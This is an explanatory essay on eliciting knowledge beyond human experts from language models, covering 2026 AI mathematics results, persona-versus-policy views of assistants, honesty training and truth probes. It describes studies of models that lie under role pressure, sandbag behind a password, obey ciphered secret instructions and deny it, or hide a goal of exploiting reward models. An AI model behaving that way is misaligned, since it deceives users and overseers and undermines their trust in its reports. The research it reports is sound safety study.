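The clearest evidence that assistants can state things nobody knew comes from mathematics, though an early claim was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the solutions were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of these problems, said "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. By finding the existing solutions, GPT-5 had shown breadth, the mildest kind of superhuman knowledge.

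Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, later built a stricter test with Bloom's help. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can use Lean, other mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers.

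Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and that four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought Astra's total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
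| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All the models Epoch AI had tested by then were trained on data that predated the solutions. Astra's verified proofs are therefore good evidence of new knowledge, as long as the formal statements match the original problems.

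The evidence for OpenAI's own release is more mixed. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as the work of an internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

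About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is about 156 results if each family has one main result. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports early problems with the papers. A sign error in one paper, which also affected two others, led to the three withdrawals, and OpenAI revised 14 more papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

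Even a verified result can be hard to interpret. In September OpenAI announced a solution, with a Lean proof, to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

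On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It released the model's output for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of a widely held assumption about the speed of algorithms. It is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until outsiders can examine that proof, it isn't evidence of new knowledge.

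It can also be hard to tell what a model contributed. If biologists shared unpublished findings with a model that then helped identify a new enzyme, some of the knowledge would have come from people through the model's input, like the overheard sentence about the warehouse in the role-playing test. There is a real dispute of this kind over Navier–Stokes. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

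### What a long search shows about the human ceiling

None of the mathematical results came from asking a truthful character what it knew. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes the usual procedure, in which people choose problems with checkable answers, a model searches through a huge number of ideas, and software checks the results. The Navier–Stokes result took 88 hours of search and another 17 of formalization and verification. Astra's two solutions in Epoch AI's official run each took about 15 hours.

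A search of this kind can exceed the human ceiling even without reinforcement learning. Suppose a base model imitating mathematicians has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a correct proof. If a user samples 3,000 independent attempts and keeps any that Lean accepts, the chance of getting at least one proof is 95 per cent. Each attempt is an imitation, but the checker determines which ones the user sees. The 2026 results therefore don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, though they do show that the limit on a single honest answer doesn't apply to a process that can test many answers.

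The proofs also may not have been latent knowledge. Astra solved problem 548 in only one of three attempts, which suggests that it found the proof by working on the problem rather than by recalling something it had withheld. A person who spends months on a problem also learns something new. The human ceiling argument is about information the model already holds when it answers, and these results provide little evidence about whether an assistant would report such information when asked.

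One mathematician's experience illustrates the difference between searching for an answer and asking for one. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), she describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results in the October release. The reply was that the result was "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. A cautious human expert would say the same about an implausible, unreviewed proof, so the reply doesn't show whether the result is true. The advice may still be good, and GPT-5.6 Sol isn't the model that wrote the paper.

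### Is the assistant a character or a policy?

When an assistant's answer can't be checked, how it answers depends on what the further training has produced. One possibility is that the model still predicts what a character would say, and training has determined which character. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model. In the strictest form of this view, the model updates its idea of the Assistant on each rewarded answer just as it would on more text in a prompt.

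Experiments on models' internal activations give this view some support. According to Marks and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis* found a direction in the activations that tracks how much the current speaker resembles an assistant. When a model was pushed away from the assistant end of this axis, it seemed to stop identifying as an AI. The same axis already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. Further training therefore seems to have selected a kind of character that the model had already learned from human writing.

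Other evidence suggests that the strict version is too simple. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin toss decides between two tasks, a probability exercise for heads and planning to poison a city's water supply for tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. A user's coin doesn't depend on the Assistant's preferences, so a model that only predicted text should not favour heads. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so later training had changed the model's predictions even for the user's words.

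The alternative is to regard the assistant as a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. Reward shapes this rule, which uses characters only when they help. Marks and colleagues describe several versions. In one, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant as an actor would. In another, training creates a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona is likely to earn a high score. In their example, a model trained to keep users engaged could switch to a more engaging persona whenever a user seems bored, even if none of its personas wanted to keep anyone engaged.

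These views lead to different predictions about whether the limit holds. If the assistant is a character, it should say what the model expects that character to know. But the character is an AI, so its knowledge need not stop where a person's does. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier AI systems enters the training data of later ones and affects the characters they play. A model trained on the news of 2026 could treat it as quite plausible that an AI knows a theorem no person has proved. It would have less reason to expect an AI to know better than historians how a medieval king died. The limit would then depend on what people have written about the abilities of AI systems.

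The character view also allows for a more hopeful prediction. Narrow training can change a model's character broadly. For example, models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it have expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. On the character view, this happens because someone who would sabotage code is more likely to be malicious in general. If so, rewarding a model for correct answers that contradict expert opinion could produce a character who knows better than the experts, and this might carry over to questions nobody can check.

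There is some reason to doubt that rewarding correct answers about experiments and forecasts would make an assistant truthful on other questions. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers, its score on a different set of misconceptions barely rose, while training on false answers lowered the score a great deal. The rewarded answers would also fit a character who knows how experiments and forecasts turn out but otherwise repeats what textbooks say.

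If the assistant is a policy, its limit should depend on what gave the rewards in training. It need not stop at human knowledge on subjects where a checker gave them. On subjects where graders did, it should say what graders find convincing, and a mechanism that picks personas could do this by presenting the kind of expert they trust most. The user would then get a well-chosen human opinion, possibly better written than any human's. The assistant would show knowledge beyond that only if habits learned from a checker happened to carry over to subjects without one.

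Neither view gives much reason to trust an assistant's answer to a question that is beyond human knowledge and that nobody can check. On the character view, it might help for developers to make it credible to the model that the Assistant knows and reports such answers, while on the policy view they need a better source of rewards.

Which view is more accurate may change. Marks and colleagues didn't find that their view became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. But they expect further expansion to give models more opportunity to learn behaviour that doesn't come from any character, and they are unsure how complete their account is even now.

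### Making dishonest models honest

Developers could also try to train honesty directly. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works on models that give false answers despite having the right information. Their five tests used versions of Claude:

| Test | What the model does | How the researchers established the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Role pressure | Lies in a role that gives it a reason to, such as campaign worker | Asked the model without the pressure, or checked against facts supplied to it |
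| Harm pressure | Picks wrong answers when the user hints at a harmful purpose | It answers the same questions correctly when they are neutral |
| Secret instruction | Obeys an instruction written in a simple cipher, then denies knowing of it | They had written the instruction |
| Password lock | Solves mathematics problems as a weaker model would, unless the prompt contains a password | It solves the same problems with the password |
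| Hidden goal | Exploits the biases of reward models and denies doing so | They had trained it to |

The first two tests used the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the other three used models that researchers had trained to conceal something. Wang and colleagues used no training examples from the tests because they wanted to reproduce the situation of someone who can't check whether a model is being honest, for example because the model has superhuman knowledge.

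The most successful method was to train the models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. In one example, a car repair adviser is told to play down dangerous faults, but admits this when the user asks whether it has any deceptive aims. This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt announcing an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65 per cent. Training on unrelated material such as code had a clearly smaller effect, so the models hadn't simply forgotten how to lie.

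The combination reached about 80 per cent or more on the first three tests in the table. With the password lock, it recovered 58 per cent of the unlocked model's performance. The hidden goal was the hardest to bring out. Honesty training got the model to reveal it 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for prompts alone. The researchers aren't certain how well the model knows its own goal.

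Some of the prompts avoided the Assistant's voice. In one, an author explains how he writes the Assistant's lines and what he is thinking. In another, the Assistant declines to answer and the model writes the user's guess instead. Wang and colleagues found that such prompts worked surprisingly well. They also trained a separate persona to always be honest, but this did no better than general honesty training. The honest persona still lied sometimes, and the ordinary Assistant became more honest too. It may therefore be difficult to train one character to report everything the model knows while another still withholds it.

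The models also judged whether their own earlier statements were false. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the untreated models averaged 0.82, and honesty training combined with the prompt raised the average to 0.88. A model that had learned to tell a particular lie could often still identify it as false in a separate conversation.

Of these tests, the password lock most closely resembles the human ceiling. Without the password, the model imitates a speaker who is worse at mathematics than it is, much as a base model might imitate a physician who is worse at estimating the risk of kidney disease. Some evidence suggests that the locked model retains the better answer. When Wang and colleagues had it write the user's next message after a wrong solution, it admitted the mistake 77 per cent of the time. It also admitted a mistake after 40 per cent of correct solutions, so an admission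 is only moderate evidence of an error. Honesty training and honesty prompts also improved the locked model's answers without any mathematical examples, so they might draw out knowledge in other cases of imitation.

But in this test the model had already learned to give the strong answers. The researchers had trained it to copy a better model whenever the password was present, so honesty training only had to bring out the same behaviour in another context. A base model, by contrast, may never have written its own estimate of a patient's risk in any context. People also knew the solutions to the mathematics problems, so an honest human character could have given them. An honest human could have answered in the other tests too, since a campaign worker could state the candidate's record and anyone who knew the cipher could read the secret instruction.

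The study is even less informative about superhuman knowledge because of how it defines a lie. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and they look for evidence of that belief in its behaviour under other conditions. If a model states the same falsehood in every context, they count it as a genuine error. A model that always answered as an honest physician would, even if it could work out more from the patient's file, would therefore score 100 per cent for honesty before any training, and the training would have no lies to remove.

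## How could anyone tell the model's own view from a simulated person's?

Checking a model's answers for contradictions can't expose a model that always answers as an honest physician would. Nobody can grade its answers about facts beyond human knowledge either. If a new prompt makes the model claim something nobody knew, a user can't tell whether the claim is the model's own estimate or the invention of a more confident simulated character.

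Testing the prompt on questions with known answers doesn't resolve this doubt, because the true answer is almost always what a well-informed person would say. Similarly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever the vault's camera shows what really happened. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of a model's own view, mostly in its internal activations.

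### The 50/50 test

In 2022, Burns proposed one such sign, an internal feature (a pattern in the model's activations) that tracks the model's own estimate of what is true. A model with superhuman knowledge might have this feature in addition to one that roughly tracks what a person would say is true. The extra feature would help it predict text by an author who is right about things people don't know, such as a list of correct answers to very hard questions. Burns guessed that the language models of the time had the feature for what a person would say, and probably none closer to the truth.

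A researcher who found both features would still have to work out which was which. Burns suggested comparing them on questions that no person can answer. The simulated person's feature should be close to 50 per cent, because a person wouldn't know, while the feature for the model's own view should be close to 0 or 100. For a claim about an alloy whose melting point nobody has measured, the first might give 52 per cent and the second 97. The researcher could then read the model's feature on any question, including those that people get wrong.

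One reader objected that people are often confident and wrong. In the 1880s the human feature would have been close to 100 per cent for the claim that the aether exists, so the test couldn't have used that question. Burns replied that the researcher can choose questions on which people have no opinion. That is a fair answer because such questions are easy to find.

Characters who are confident about everything are harder to deal with. An astrologer or a fictional oracle has firm opinions on questions that experts would put at 50/50, so a feature that tracks such a character's opinions would also pass the test. Burns discussed one such case, a feature for what a malicious AI would say. He suggested, only as a rough sketch, that a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies, which should make them easier to predict from the liar's part of the activations than from the honest part.

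The test also assumes that a confident reading means the model has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims, which have no agreed truth value. None of the methods they tried did this reliably.

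### Looking for a feature that is consistent

A researcher has to find the features before running the 50/50 test. A probe trained on human labels might only predict what people believe. Burns and his colleagues therefore developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe reads the activations for each version and outputs a probability that it is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". (A correction beforehand removes the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No".) Training then minimizes this loss, summed over all the questions:

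$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to the other has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45.

The second term includes something like the 50/50 test. On a question beyond human knowledge, a feature for human opinion gives 0.5 for both answers, for a loss of 0.25, while a confident feature has almost no loss. Training on such questions should steer the probe away from ordinary human opinion, but not from the astrologer's confident opinion.

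CCS probes were right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for asking the models directly. This comparison is slightly biased towards CCS because the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and his colleagues used whichever direction scored better on the test questions, so a probe could never do worse than chance. Burns also said the results didn't show that anyone could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or recover superhuman knowledge.

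### Many features are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency doesn't single out knowledge. For any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to every question, a probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has zero loss, because the two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero. The rule could be the truth, the vault guard's opinion, or whether the question contains an even number of letters.

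The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, and a simple probe may be unable to compute some of these rules. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which a probe should sort into positive and negative. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

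A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone agrees with. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The activations still contained information about the review, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word Alice used matched the answer at the end of the prompt, rather than what she believed.

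That explanation doesn't fit another of their tests, in which Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify a text's topic, and earlier examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half of them repeated her wrong answers for companies and gave correct answers for everything else. The two other methods mostly gave the correct answers.

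Burns expected a model to have few features that behave like truth. He thought one to three yes-or-no facts about the right feature would probably be enough to identify it, and that needing ten, which can distinguish 1,024 features, would not be much worse. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from tracking the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

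In principle the number could be far larger. Suppose a model stores 100 unrelated facts, each along its own direction in the space of activations, and negating a fact reverses its direction. A simple probe can then label each fact true or false independently, so $2^{100}$ probes treat every statement and its negation consistently. Real models probably don't store facts this neatly, and stricter logical rules would exclude many of these probes, such as any that labels "P" and "if P then Q" true but "Q" false. But a sensible person's beliefs mostly follow those rules too, so the rules would not exclude a probe that tracks such beliefs.

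In the discussion of Burns's post, Christiano argued that the most important factor is how simply a model represents the truth. He didn't expect other truth-like features to be much of a problem if a very simple probe could read the truth, because working out what merely looks true takes more computation. He thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler, at least until models were some way past human level. But he saw less reason to expect models to have simple representations of facts that people don't understand.

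His argument is less reassuring for base models. A base model predicts the next word by computing what the current speaker would say, so the speaker's opinion may be as easy to read from the activations as the truth.

### Bob's mistakes and Alice's answers

A probe might still separate the model's own view from a simulated person's if it learned to detect truth in one setting and was then tested in another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such a test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight open models separately on 12 kinds of question, producing 96 versions. Each version learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. For instance, Bob places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

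The researchers trained probes on prompts naming Alice, where the correct answer and the answer the model was about to write fit the labels equally well. They then tested the probes on prompts naming Bob, where the two answers differ. Probes on the network's middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder version, they trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's. The probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored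 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores.

CCS recovered 54 per cent under the same conditions. When the researchers instead trained it on all the questions and both characters, as its designers intended, it recovered only 15 per cent. Training probes without labels therefore gave no advantage in this test.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while it writes a mistaken character's answer. But a user could also have gotten the right answer without a probe, by changing "Bob" to "Alice" in the prompt. A probe would be more valuable if no prompt could produce a character who, like Alice, gives the right answer, and the human ceiling argument is about such cases.

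### Why "harder" is not "superhuman"

Mallen and colleagues measured difficulty in simple ways, such as the size of the numbers in a sum, the population of a city, or how well another model did on the question. They chose questions whose answers people can look up or calculate, because they needed reliable answers to measure progress.

Easy and hard sums are the same kind of question and use the same human concepts, so a probe that works on both might still not work for facts that people have no words for.

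Alice is always right in this test, so a probe that tracks what a well-informed person would say scores the same as one that tracks the truth. The test shows that probes can distinguish the truth from the beliefs of someone who confuses east with north, but to elicit superhuman knowledge, they would have to distinguish the truth from the beliefs of the best experts.

Even a mistaken speaker may sometimes make a probe give wrong results. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed written conversations to a Gemma model, including role-play and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The direction in the activations that marked factual answers stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that factual answers looked false and false ones looked factual.

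The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probes could reliably detect factuality, and lasted through the later layers. Choosing a middle layer, which worked for Bob, would not have avoided it. Sturgeon and colleagues had found that playing Darwin only slightly changed how a model represented truth internally, so the effect seems to depend on the conversation or the probe. Researchers can't assume that a probe validated on one character will work on another.

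### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe with prompting. They scored each candidate answer by the probability that the model would write it, and also by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The second score was better in every case, so a user can get some unspoken knowledge out of a model by having it judge answers instead of producing them. The probe did better than both scores for all three models and all four types of fact.

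In one example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code. The model gave "BMW" a 76 per cent probability and almost never wrote "Volvo Buses". When asked to judge the answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98 per cent chance of being correct. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and put both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

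The practical gain was much smaller. Taking the model's most probable word at each step gave the right answer to 21.2 per cent of the questions, averaged over the three models. Sampling 1,000 answers and using the probe to choose one raised this to 23.7 per cent. Adding the correct answer whenever the model had failed to produce it raised it to 32.0 per cent. The probe can identify many correct answers that the model almost never writes, but someone else has to suggest them, and nobody can do that for a fact beyond human knowledge.

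The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers, so part of its lead may come from learning what the researchers counted as correct. Since every fact came from a public database, tracking what the database contains would explain the probe's choices just as well as tracking what is true.

### A task on which models beat people

To show that a method elicits more than human opinion, researchers need a task that people do badly but whose answers can still be checked. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses blog posts by people who had stated their gender. The task is to read two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which one the man wrote. Human readers were right about 60 per cent of the time.

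Their method, internal coherence maximization, doesn't use a probe. It has a base model label a set of examples and searches for the labels that fit together best, using the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, $I$ counts the contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I$. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express one idea. It would be a contradiction, for example, to label post A as more likely than post B to be the man's, and also post B as more likely than post A.

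The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if the score falls, which helps it recover from a bad start. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

The table compares accuracy, in per cent, after training on different labels. CCS is the exception, since it only trains a probe.

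| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On the first two tasks, asking the base model directly often did no better than guessing, even with a carefully designed prompt. The new method did almost as well as training on the correct answers, without using any of them, so the models must already have had most of the ability.

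The gender task is the most relevant to the human ceiling. The method's labels were right nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for human readers' guesses. This shows that the method is more accurate than individual readers, but not that it found the model's own view. The method always picks the most probable label, which can work like a vote among many simulated readers and so be more accurate than any one of them.

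An ordinary method was also enough to beat people. The GPT-4o labels were its majority answers after it was asked about each pair ten times. A model trained on those labels scored 77 per cent, close to the best result, so GPT-4o was evidently not limited to what a typical reader could tell.

The Llama models' training data may also have included the test material, since the blog collection dates from 2006. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this, but they give some reasons to think it wasn't a serious problem. They also used a version of their method to train a Claude 4 assistant without human labels. It scored about as well overall as an assistant trained with human labels, though lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model did the scoring, so this doesn't show that the assistant had knowledge beyond what human graders could recognize.

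### When human belief is the more prominent feature

The method finds only ideas already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not infer this preference, and its labels were no better than chance.

Researchers can easily notice that failure when they know the right answers. A more dangerous failure would be labels that fit together well but express the wrong idea. On questions beyond human knowledge, "what people believe" might be more prominent than "what is true", and a search for the most coherent labels would then return labels that match what people believe.

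Canavan and colleagues tested for such failures using questions with known answers. They took statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The methods also did worse on mathematics when the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

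The methods included plain prompts, prompts containing the model's own labels, CCS, and a probe trained on easy questions about which of two numbers is larger. Combining several probes, or mixing easy labelled questions with hard unlabelled ones, helped only partly.

### Questions that experts got wrong

A more direct test would use scientific questions that researchers settled after a model's training data ended. Suppose most experts had been right about 160 of these questions and wrong about 40. A probe that perfectly tracks expert opinion would score 80 per cent overall, and so would a probe that tracks the model's own estimates, if these are right 80 per cent of the time on both groups. But on the 40 questions that experts got wrong, the first probe would get none right and the second would get 32.

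TruthfulQA does something similar for popular misconceptions, but Lin and colleagues supported its reference answers with public sources such as Wikipedia, which would probably repeat any mistake that experts share. Models trained only on old text would allow a stricter test, because later science has corrected many beliefs that experts held in 1930.

A probe that passed such a test would have gone beyond the expert opinion of the time. But it might still track what people would conclude with better evidence rather than the truth, since the two are the same for every question that anyone can use in the test.
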